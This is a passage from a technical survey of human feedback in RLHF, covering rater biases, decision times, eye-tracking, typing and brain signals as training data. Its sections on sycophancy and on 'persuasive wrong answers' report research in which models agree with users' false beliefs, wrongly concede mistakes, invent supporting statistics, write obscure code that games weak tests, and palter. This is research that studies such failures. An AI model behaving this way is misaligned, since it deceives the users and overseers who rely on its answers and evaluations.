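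Other crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answer sounded, but it is unclear whether assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more confident. In an earlier round with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most and factual errors lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on such scores would penalise such refusals more heavily than factual errors.

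It is less certain whether RLHF then makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

One possible remedy is a written checklist. Crowdworkers who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score produced scores that tracked those errors more closely. But they had trouble judging each item separately. When researchers showed them an answer to a different prompt, they rightly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it, even though the mismatch didn't make its statements less true.

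Developers also use written rubrics directly as a reward, which can bring back length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics went to criteria for what an answer should contain. Longer answers met more of these criteria, and the policy's answers grew longer in training, as they do with an ordinary reward model.

### Agreement with the user

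Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in human preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters were more likely to choose truthful answers and answers that agreed with the user, and agreement was consistently among the most predictive features.

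The researchers then directly tested the choice between truth and agreement. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. A language model generated 4,096 answers agreeing with each misconception, and a reward model picked the most convincing. The researchers compared this answer with either a bare correction or one that explained why the user was wrong.

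The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, five per pair and without internet access, also compared these two kinds of answer. They tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. When they chose wrongly, they apparently could not tell which answer was right. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, because they were judging someone else's conversation.

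The effect on training was mixed. When the Claude 2 reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three measured forms of sycophancy declined. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to adjust its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it and to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so the reward model was not its only source, but reinforcement learning did not remove it. Adding a user request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation led the reward model to pick more truthful ones.

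Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. After post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, every model showed a tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected, which was largely absent before. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training, so this result does not show that raters' comparisons alone are the cause.

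Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their answers in 4 to 11% of cases when asked only "Are you sure?" These figures can't be compared to measure progress, because the second challenge is milder and the first figure counts admissions of error, whether or not the final answer changed.

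### Persuasive wrong answers

A policy might also learn to make its errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained two versions with PPO, using a reward model built from human judgements on this task for one and from Arena votes for the other. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote programs. They rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

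To get careful judgements, the researchers trained and screened 35 readers and 10 programmers, and paid them more for correct verdicts. Readers had the passage and three minutes per question, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The last two columns below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
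|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while accuracy barely changed. The trained reading model backed wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the tests raters wrote for it. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. As a check, the researchers trained models with a reward for being truly correct. Accuracy improved, and these models misled people far less.

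Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. One weakness is that, by Wen and colleagues' own description, the inputs for the reading task include the question and the answer options but not the passage, so the reward model could judge an argument only by how plausible it sounded. Training a policy this way strongly rewards it for sounding right and does little to teach it to read better.

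Chandna and colleagues call their counter-evidence partial, and they do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The percentages in the table are poor evidence about RLHF as developers normally practise it. But they suggest that screening raters and paying them for accuracy is not enough once a policy has learned to produce plausible errors, whatever the cause.

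*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also finds that higher approval can come with less honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Better raters or a different method

Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if developers could address it with better RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a different method. Mistakes from haste or inattention are tractable. For instance, developers can remove a reason to rush by paying raters by the hour instead of by the item. Tasks that are too hard for people to judge are a fundamental problem, and so is models' ability to mislead raters. More time alone does not solve these problems. Casper and colleagues cite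 Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose raters had no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

This is the argument for giving raters AI help, in which a model points out possible errors, writes test cases or argues against another model, and a person decides. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters here. Replacing raters with a model doesn't guarantee better judgements either, as the length bias in Olmo 3's preference pairs showed.

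Other problems would remain even if every rater were careful. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an answer of type A is always worth 1 to the rater. Type B is worth 10, but raters recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it at 0. On average B gets a rating of 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. Because comparisons don't record how much better the winning answer was, a reward model trained on them will favour A. A single reward model also has to merge the preferences of people who disagree, usually in favour of the majority.

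Developers often judge a reward model by training a policy with it and asking people whether they like the results. Casper and colleagues point out that human approval then serves as both the training signal and the test. They describe a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using ratings from people who saw only a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp. A second group of raters watching the same image would have approved it too.

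## Decision time as a measure of how strong a preference is

A preference pair records which answer a rater chose but not how strongly they preferred it, and the time they took to choose may help to indicate this. People tend to choose quickly when they much prefer one option, and slowly when the two seem about equally good. A reward model could learn more from each comparison if it were also trained on how strong the preference was. For example, if a rater strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody compared them. Asking raters how strongly they feel takes extra effort, but software can record their decision times with almost none.

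### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists and neuroscientists often describe a choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model, which assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and changes at an average rate *v*, with random fluctuations. The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches a barrier at +*a*, and the second if it reaches −*a*. The rate *v* is the difference in value between the options, so its size is the strength of the preference. The barrier *a* represents caution. Someone with a higher barrier takes longer but chooses more consistently.

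Count a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1. If the fluctuations have a variance of one per unit of time, then

$$\text{average choice} = \tanh(av), \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives *v*/*a*, the strength of the preference relative to the person's caution. For the choices alone, the model makes the same predictions as Bradley-Terry, with 2*av* as the difference between the two scores. The table gives its predictions for *a* = 1.

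| Strength *v* | Chance of choosing the first option | Average choice | Average time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.9999 | 0.20 | 5 |

Strengths of 3 and 5 both lead to the same choice more than 99.7% of the time. Even at a strength of 3, there is a 78% chance that 100 comparisons all come out the same way, so it is hard to tell the two strengths apart from choices. The average decision times differ clearly, at 0.33 and 0.20. For weak preferences, choices are more informative than times. Between strengths of 0 and 0.5, the chance of choosing the first option rises from 50% to 73%, while the average time falls by only 8%.

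A single decision time is weak evidence of how strong a preference is, because times vary a lot between decisions. At a preference strength of 3, their standard deviation is 0.19, more than half the average.

### Tests with simulated decisions

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the ratio to a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks what to try next and learns from the result. The program showed a simulated person pairs of options and had a limited time to find their favourite. It divided the average choice for each pair by the average decision time, then used linear regression on these ratios to estimate the person's tastes.

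The researchers based the simulations on real people's food choices. In one dataset, 42 people chose between gambles, each with an equal chance of two foods. In another, 31 people compared snacks with a fixed reference snack, and in the third, 39 people chose between two snacks. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person and used it to generate new choices and decision times. On all three datasets, the program found the favourite more reliably when it used decision times as well as choices. The researchers plot the error rates but don't give a single number for the improvement. In a separate test on synthetic data, decision times helped most when preferences were strong and did no harm when they were weak.

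In the food simulations, the strategy of learning only from choices and concentrating on close pairs did worse than the others. Choices between close pairs are more informative, but people make them slowly, and the program has no information in advance about which pairs are close.

Reward models for chatbots pose a harder problem, because raters usually judge each pair only once, which leaves no average to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, first train a rough reward model on the choices and another model to predict the average time for each pair. With *a* = 1, they then train the final reward model to minimise the average of

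$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde{r} - r\,t\big)^2$$

Here *Y* is the choice, *T* is the recorded time, *t* is the predicted average time, and r̃ and *r* are the rough and final models' estimates of the difference in reward. The middle term reduces the effect of errors in the predicted time on the final estimate. Suppose the true difference is 3 and the true average time is 0.33, but the time model predicts 0.40. Without the middle term, the estimate would approach 0.995/0.40, or about 2.5, however much data there was. With the middle term and a rough estimate of 2.7, it approaches 2.95.

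All choices and decision times in their experiments were simulated. In one experiment, a random neural network supplied the true rewards for 2,000 training pairs. Adding decision times reduced the mean squared error of the learned rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 with the barrier at 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 with the barrier at 2.5. The reward lost by picking the worse option in new pairs fell less, by 15% and 18% respectively. On that measure, the version without the middle term did nearly as well.

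Another experiment used real AI-generated images and their prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, with true rewards from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. Decision times again reduced the error, but they were simulated, because nobody had timed the people who originally compared the images. Both this work and that of Li and colleagues simulated people who follow the drift-diffusion model, so the results show how much decision times help if real people follow it too. Neither study used answers written by language models.

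### Tests with people's own decision times

Decision times could also help when a single reward model has to merge the preferences of people who disagree, a problem described in the previous section. Suppose 65 of 100 raters prefer answer A with a strength of 1, and the other 35 prefer B with a strength of 3. With *a* = 1, A wins about 57% of comparisons, although the average preference favours B by 0.4. The raters who prefer B take 0.33 on average and the others take 0.76, so we can tell from the times which group has the stronger preference.

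Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, weight each choice according to how long the rater took to make it. They prove that with enough data this recovers the average preference, even if the raters are anonymous and make only one choice each. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model can't always adapt to a new person's preferences from choices alone, but can from choices and decision times together.

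Echenique and colleagues tested their method on data from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and then tried to recover that average from up to 5,000 anonymous choices. The preferences had two components, amount and delay, so each estimate was a direction in a plane. Estimates that used decision times as well as choices came within about 4 degrees of the average, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for choices alone. The improvement is real but small, and the options were only amounts and dates, which are quick to read.

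*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan et al., 2026) studied a task closer to the comparisons used in RLHF. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, with the prompt for each pair. They chose an image with an arrow key, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. An eye tracker recorded their gaze as they chose. Each choice took 11 seconds on average.

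The researchers then tried to predict which choices people had made with high confidence, testing each prediction model on people left out of its training data. Response time alone gave 58.1% accuracy, barely better than the 55% from always guessing "not high". The number of times a person's gaze moved between the two images gave 66.1%. When people were less confident, they took longer and also switched their gaze more often, 0.38 times a second at low confidence compared with 0.31 at high confidence.

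However, accuracy understates how useful response time is. Given one high-confidence choice and one other, a model using response time would pick out the high-confidence one 66% of the time, and a model using gaze switches would do so 70% of the time. Confidence also differs from strength of preference, since a person can be sure that one image is slightly better.

Gaze predicted the choice itself with 75.1% accuracy, mainly because people usually looked at the chosen image just before pressing the key. Without the last fixation, accuracy was 67.6%. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider this too low for gaze to replace asking people. They suggest using gaze to give uncertain judgements less weight or send them for review, but they did not train a reward model this way.

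### A test on language-model answers

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test for chatbots. Its method assumes only that when one rater judges texts of similar length, faster choices reflect stronger preferences, so it doesn't rely on the drift-diffusion model. It trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of pairs that the rater decided faster. With simulated decision times, the method matched an ordinary reward model using 61 to 83% as much data.

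The real decision times came from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers, with four judgements per pair. The researchers trained reward models on one judgement per pair and tried several measures of preference strength. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

| Measure of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None, choices only | 52.6% |
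| Time spent on the judgement | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Strength stated by the rater | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Decision times worked no better than random numbers as a measure of preference strength, and both worked worse than using no measure. Agreement among raters did help, so the method can benefit from a good measure. In this dataset, decision time mostly reflected the amount of text (a correlation of 0.47). Its correlation with agreement among raters was only −0.05, or −0.08 within each rater's own judgements.

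The way time was measured may explain this result. The recorded times covered the whole annotation, in which raters also stated the strength of their preference, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and gave justifications. The result is therefore evidence against using total annotation time, but it does not show whether the time taken for the choice alone would work. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times.

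### Correcting times for long answers

A recorded time includes non-decision time, which a person spends taking in the options and pressing the key. Ignoring it made little difference in the simulations by Li and colleagues. For the 31 people judging snacks against a reference, the fitted non-decision time averaged only 0.37 seconds. But a rater who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers, which would obscure a difference of a second or two in deciding.

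One way to correct for reading time is to predict it for each rater from the text and subtract it from the total. The method of Sawarni and colleagues tolerates small errors in non-decision time, but the error in a predicted reading time could easily be longer than the decision. People also judge while they read. If a rater spots a serious mistake in the first sentence and skips the rest, the short reading time is a sign of a strong preference, and subtracting the predicted time would leave a negative number. Kaufmann and colleagues tried a simpler correction, comparing times only between texts of similar length, and it didn't help.

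Distraction lengthens decision time, which makes a strong preference look weak. Researchers usually correct for this by removing or capping extreme times. For the same snack data, Li and colleagues dropped responses faster than 200 milliseconds or slower than five standard deviations above the mean. An upper limit like this catches a ten-minute break, but not a 20-second glance at a phone during a three-minute task. Software could pause the clock when the rater leaves the window, and Li and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to detect lapses of attention.

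Careless raters cause the opposite error, because someone who clicks without reading seems to have very strong preferences. The minimum time should therefore depend on the length of the text. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that fast, low-quality raters may be one reason decision times did worse than random order in a test that pooled all raters.

Correcting for interface delays requires better timestamps. If a page always takes half a second to load, the developer can subtract that, but connection speeds vary, and some chatbots display their answers gradually. The rater's own device should record when both answers were fully visible and when the rater clicked. Any further questions should be timestamped separately, so that time spent on them isn't counted as decision time.

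Raters also differ in caution. At a strength of 3, raising the barrier from 1 to 2 doubles the average time from 0.33 to 0.67, so the more cautious rater's preference would look half as strong. Echenique and colleagues' method assumes that all raters have the same barrier. Comparing times only within the same rater avoids this assumption but requires many judgements from each person and a record of who made them.

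## Reading times, typing pauses and brain recordings as extra training targets

Before RLHF became standard, researchers had already trained language-processing programs on people's reading times, typing pauses and brain activity. They wanted to improve the programs at tasks such as finding the phrases in a sentence or answering questions about a passage, not to learn which answers people prefer. They hoped these signals would provide information that is hard to learn from text alone.

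### Learning the task and the signal together

The usual method is to make the signal an extra prediction target. Researchers call this multi-task learning, because one model learns two tasks using many of the same parameters, with one output for the main task and another for the signal. Training minimises

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{signal}}$$

where α sets the weight of the signal. With α at 0.3, the signal loss counts for a little under half as much as the task loss. After training, the developer can drop the second output, and the finished model needs only text.

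Training a model to predict typing pauses could help because people tend to pause longer before a new phrase than within one. A model that predicts pauses well has probably learned something about phrases, and this can improve its performance on the main task because both outputs rely on the same internal representations. The pauses and the main-task labels can come from different sentences.

A second target might also help only because it reduces overfitting on a small set of training examples, which almost any sensible target might do. To test whether the human data matter, researchers can retrain the model with the recordings shuffled so that they no longer match the words. If shuffled recordings help just as much, the improvement didn't come from anything people did while reading or typing.

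### Typing pauses as hints about grammar

*Keystroke dynamics as signal for shallow syntactic parsing* (Plank, 2016) was the first paper to use keystroke logs to improve a language-processing model. The logs contained 7,699 sentences, which 38 students typed as free-text answers in a university test on spreadsheet modelling. Plank measured the pause before each word, from the release of the previous key to the press of the next one.

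One student typed "Coefficient of determination is a measure used in", pausing for 31 seconds before "is" and 2 seconds before "measure". All the other pauses were under half a second. The two long pauses match the grammar only partly, since the first follows a complete phrase, "Coefficient of determination", but the second separates "a" from "measure".

Plank labelled each pause by comparing it with the typist's own median, because some people type faster than others. The width of the categories depended on the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a pause and that median. For a typist with a median of 200 milliseconds and a deviation of 80, the four categories would be under 200, 200 to 240, 240 to 280, and longer. Each label also recorded whether the word began or continued a run of words in the same category. Punctuation had its own label.

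A recurrent neural network learned to predict these labels alongside one of two parsing tasks. Chunking divides a sentence into simple phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. CCG supertagging gives each word a detailed grammatical category. For example, it categorises "the" as a word that combines with a noun on its right to form a noun phrase. Both tasks used training text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Plank tested chunking on two sets of Twitter posts to see whether pauses helped with unfamiliar and untidy writing.

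With typing pauses as an extra training target, the F1 score for chunking rose from 73.61 to 74.32 on one Twitter set and from 66.65 to 66.91 on the other. F1 combines the share of the model's phrases that are correct with the share of the true phrases that it finds. Supertagging accuracy rose from 92.41% to 92.62%. Most of the chunking improvement was on noun phrases. In a tweet about football, for instance, the model trained without pauses labelled "utd" in "Man utd" as a verb phrase, while the model trained with pauses labelled it correctly.

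The gains were statistically significant, but the test doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, and Plank used a single random seed throughout. The chunking scores are averages over 38 models, each trained on one student's pauses. On the larger Twitter set, pauses from 25 of the 38 students helped, while a model trained on everyone's pauses together did worse at chunking. Plank reports no test with shuffled pauses, so we can't tell how much of these small gains came from the typing.

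Typing data are no longer so scarce. In *Logging Keystrokes in Writing by English Learners*, Velentzas, Caines and colleagues (2024) released logs from 1,006 people who each copied a text and wrote an essay. They also cite a collection from 168,000 people who only copied text, which requires much less planning than writing. Sharing such data carries a privacy risk, because typing rhythm is distinctive enough that security researchers use it to verify who is typing.

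### Collections of eye movements and brain activity

Eye-tracking data are harder to collect, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute their scarcity to expensive equipment and privacy concerns. Researchers who train models on reading times therefore mostly reuse a few public collections.

| Corpus | Readers | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 10 | 2,368 sentences from newspaper articles |
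| ZuCo 1.0 | 12 | 1,100 sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia |
| GECO | 33 | A novel of about 5,000 sentences |
| Provo | 84 | 55 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction |
| OneStop | 360 | 30 articles from the *Guardian* |

ZuCo, the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus, combines eye movements with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, for 12 native English speakers as they read. An EyeLink 1000 Plus eye tracker and a 128-channel EEG system each took 500 measurements a second, as Ren and Xiong (2021) describe in *CogAlign*. GECO, the Ghent Eye-Tracking Corpus, covers 14 English speakers and 19 Dutch-English bilinguals who read a complete Agatha Christie novel while an EyeLink 1000 tracked their eyes. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (2024) calls OneStop the largest eye-tracking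 corpus of people reading in English as their first language, but its 30 articles are very little text by the standards of language models.

### Reading times and reading comprehension

In *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020) recorded the eye movements of 269 people in an earlier stage of the OneStop collection. Each person read 54 paragraphs and answered a multiple-choice question about each. Some saw the question before the paragraph, and the others only afterwards. Those who saw the question first spent more time on the part of the text needed to answer it, while the others spent slightly less time there than elsewhere.

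The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to choose the right answer and also predict how readers had divided their time among the words. They divided the total time a reader spent on each word by the reader's time on the whole passage, so a word that took 300 milliseconds out of 30 seconds counted as 1%. They averaged these shares over readers who had answered correctly, about six for each combination of question and paragraph. The best weight α was usually between 0.2 and 0.4.

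They also replaced the reading times with other measures of how important each word is. The table gives the accuracy of the larger of two RoBERTa models on paragraphs from articles not used in training. In the last column, the model had already been trained on RACE, a large set of questions from English exams in Chinese schools.

| Extra training target | Without RACE | With RACE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 85.9% |
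| Computed similarity between each word and the question | 78.9% | 87.3% |
| Reading times for unrelated articles (Dundee) | 78.2% | 86.6% |
| Reading times of people who had not seen the question | 80.2% | 87.0% |
| Hand-marked passages needed for the answer | 80.7% | 86.5% |
| Reading times of people who had seen the question | 80.5% | 88.0% |

Without training on RACE, reading times from people who knew the question raised accuracy by 17.6 percentage points, and a similarity score computed from the text raised it by 16.0. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a reasonable second target, and people's eye movements added little. Reading times from people who knew the question did best in three of the four tests on these articles, but their lead over the strongest alternatives was not statistically significant. None of the comparisons used shuffled gaze. On RACE questions, the large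 model already trained on RACE improved only from 82.9% to 83.0%.

### CogAlign: matching text to gaze and EEG

Ren and Xiong wanted to improve a model using brain activity as well as gaze. EEG recordings are noisy, and much of the signal is unrelated to the task, so they did not train the model to predict the recordings directly. Instead, a shared encoder received text and recordings in turn and converted both into the same kind of internal representation. A second component, the discriminator, classified each representation as coming from text or from a recording. Training rewarded the encoder when the discriminator was wrong, which pushed the representations of text and recordings closer together. The system also learned to give more weight to the parts of the recordings that were useful for the task. The finished model needed only text as input.

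The CogAlign experiments used 700 ZuCo sentences and averaged the signals over all the readers. The tasks were finding names of people, places and organisations, judging whether a film review was positive, negative or neutral, and identifying relations such as which award a person had won. Compared with a model trained on text alone, CogAlign raised F1 from 83.5 to 86.8 for names, from 58.3 to 65.4 for reviews and from 75.3 to 78.9 for relations.

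The researchers ran a harder test of whether the benefit would carry over to other datasets for the same task that had no recordings. CogAlign was trained on both the ZuCo sentences and the new dataset, so they also trained a text-only model on both.

| Training | F1, names in Wikipedia | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset only | 75.19 | 56.40 |
| New dataset and ZuCo text | 76.42 | 56.99 |
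| CogAlign with gaze | 76.17 | 57.27 |
| CogAlign with EEG | 75.93 | 57.10 |
| CogAlign with gaze and EEG | 77.76 | 58.32 |

For names, the extra sentences alone account for almost half of CogAlign's best gain, and gaze or EEG alone did worse than adding the text. Gaze and EEG together beat the extra text by about 1.3 points on both tasks. Ren and Xiong report no test with shuffled or random signals, which would have been useful because noise fed into the shared encoder might also have reduced overfitting. The baseline was also weak, since it combined word representations from 2014 with a small recurrent network when much stronger pretrained models such as RoBERTa were already available.

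### Teaching GPT-2 to predict reading times

The results so far come from models that learned a specific task. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) instead changed a general language model to make it respond to text more like a human reader. The method relies on surprisal theory, which holds that a word takes more effort to process the more unexpected it is. A word's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

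Their method fitted a linear regression to predict how long people looked at each word before moving on, using GPT-2's surprisal for the word, the word's length and its overall frequency. It then adjusted GPT-2 so that the best regression would fit better. The method resembles DPO, but uses a regression on reading times in place of the Bradley-Terry model of choices. Some versions added a KL penalty for drifting from the original GPT-2.

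The researchers used three sizes of GPT-2 and the Dundee, Provo and ZuCo data to measure how much surprisal improved predictions of reading times beyond what word length and frequency could explain. Training increased this contribution by 16 to 81% when the training and test sentences came from the same corpus, and by 2 to 37% when they came from different ones.

As a control, they repeated the training using random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real reading times. The increase was then at most about 9%, and often zero, so GPT-2 had generally learned something about readers from the real data. But the benefit did not always transfer between datasets. When the largest model was trained on ZuCo and tested on Provo, real reading times produced an increase of 2.1% and random numbers produced 2.4%.

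The model became worse at its original task of predicting the next word, as shown by its higher perplexity. It was also slightly less reliable at preferring a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one and at supplying the last word of a story. Its text became more repetitive. For the medium-sized model trained on Provo, the share of different words fell from 84% to 68%. A strong KL penalty reduced the damage but also made the model worse at predicting reading times.

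This trade-off fits earlier findings. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) cites several studies in which larger or more accurate language models did not predict reading times better than smaller ones. A likely reason, mentioned by Kiegeland and colleagues, is that large models predict rare words such as names better than people do. To match human readers, a model has to assign lower probabilities to words that it could have predicted. The experiment shows that a model can become less useful while becoming more like a human reader. It doesn't rule out a benefit from multi-task learning, because GPT-2 had no main task to learn alongside the reading times.

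### Brain-tuning

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, got better results with models that process speech. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from a radio show. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and the scanner took an image about every two seconds. The researchers trained three speech models, each with about 90 million parameters, to predict activity at 30,000 to 50,000 points in the listener's brain from the audio, making a separate version for each listener. They then tested the models on other tasks, such as transcribing speech and recognising words.

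Brain-tuned models did better than the originals on every task except recognising emotions, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. As a control, the researchers rearranged the brain recordings in blocks so that they no longer matched the audio. Models tuned on these recordings generally did worse than before tuning. In two other controls, further training on the audio alone made little difference, and training the models to imitate a speech model about nine times larger helped less than brain recordings on most tasks.

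The reason the method works is less clear. Moussa and colleagues argue that it teaches the models more about meaning, since they were built mainly around sound. In two of the three models, predictions of activity in the brain's language regions improved by about 30%. The third, part of OpenAI's Whisper, showed no significant improvement there but still did much better on the tasks. Whisper had often started close to the score it would get by always guessing the most common answer, which made large gains easier.

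Later work supports the idea that brain recordings shift speech models towards meaning. *BrainWavLM* (2025) reports that tuning a speech model on brain recordings made its final layers more sensitive to meaning and less to sound, and improved predictions of brain activity for people whose recordings were not used in training. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) instead trains a language model to lose information that predicts brain activity, while a second loss preserves its ability to model language. This tests whether other language skills depend on that information.

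Chatbots may not gain as much, because they learn from vast amounts of text and already represent meaning far better than a small speech model does. To see what human data might still add, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Humanizing Language Models*, compared representations of words derived from text, from brain recordings and from behaviour such as free association, in which people give the first words that come to mind. They measured how similar the words were to one another in each source, then checked whether these similarities matched across sources.

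Behaviour and brain data both contained information that differed from that in text. Behaviour was better at capturing how pleasant or exciting a word is and how much control it suggests. These emotional dimensions seem more relevant to what people care about than phrase boundaries are. However, people give free associations on purpose, so this result is not evidence that reading times or typing pauses contain the same information. Hussain and colleagues also studied representations of single words and did not test whether a chatbot trained on such data would give better answers.

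### Typing rhythm in conversations with chatbots

Typing is the easiest of these signals to collect because chatbot users already type constantly. Schütz, Cherif and colleagues (2026), in *Typing Behavior in Human-LLM Interaction*, asked 36 people to do easy and hard tasks with a language model, on computers and phones. On hard tasks, people pressed more keys, typed more slowly, paused more often and reported a heavier workload. But their typing did not predict how useful they found the model's answers. Typing rhythm may help a chatbot detect that someone is struggling with a request, but these results don't support using it to reward good answers.

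No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have turned keystroke timing into a reward or a preference label to align a large language model. The closest is *ExPerT* (2026), which uses typing to adapt answers to how much the user knows about a subject. Its input includes the user's question and, for each word, a summary of how long the user held each key, the gaps between key presses, and the number of backspaces.

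An example from *ExPerT* shows how hard such records are to interpret. A user typed "Explain the symmetry elements of molecules." The average gap between key presses was 0.13 seconds for "the" but 4.1 seconds for "Explain", with a standard deviation of 21.5 seconds. One very long pause probably produced the figures for "Explain". The user may have been working out how to phrase a question on an unfamiliar topic, or doing something else.

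## GazeReward: predicted eye movements inside a reward model

GazeReward is a reward model that takes in reading times as well as text and tries to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The experiments in the previous section used reading times to improve models at other tasks, such as finding names or answering questions. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues released the paper in October 2024, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted it for 2025.

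GazeReward predicts gaze from the text, so a developer can add gaze data to any English preference dataset at little cost. The main doubt about the method is that predicted gaze may give the reward model no new information, because the model already has the text.

### Two models that predict gaze

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared two existing gaze-prediction models, both trained on public eye-tracking corpora. Huang and Hollenstein's predictor is a small recurrent network with 17.5 million parameters. It was trained on the Dundee, GECO and ZuCo corpora and ZuCo 2.0, a follow-up with 18 readers. For each token, it outputs one number representing predicted total reading time. Its developers divided every recorded time by the average for that corpus, then sorted the times into groups of nearly equal size, from shortest to longest. The output is therefore a position on a scale from short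 to long, not a time in milliseconds.

Li and Rudzicz's predictor is a 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the two ZuCo corpora and Provo. It predicts five measures for each word: first fixation duration, go-past time, total reading time, the number of fixations, and the proportion of readers who looked at the word. RoBERTa can take only 512 tokens at once, so the researchers fed it longer conversations in overlapping pieces and blended the results.

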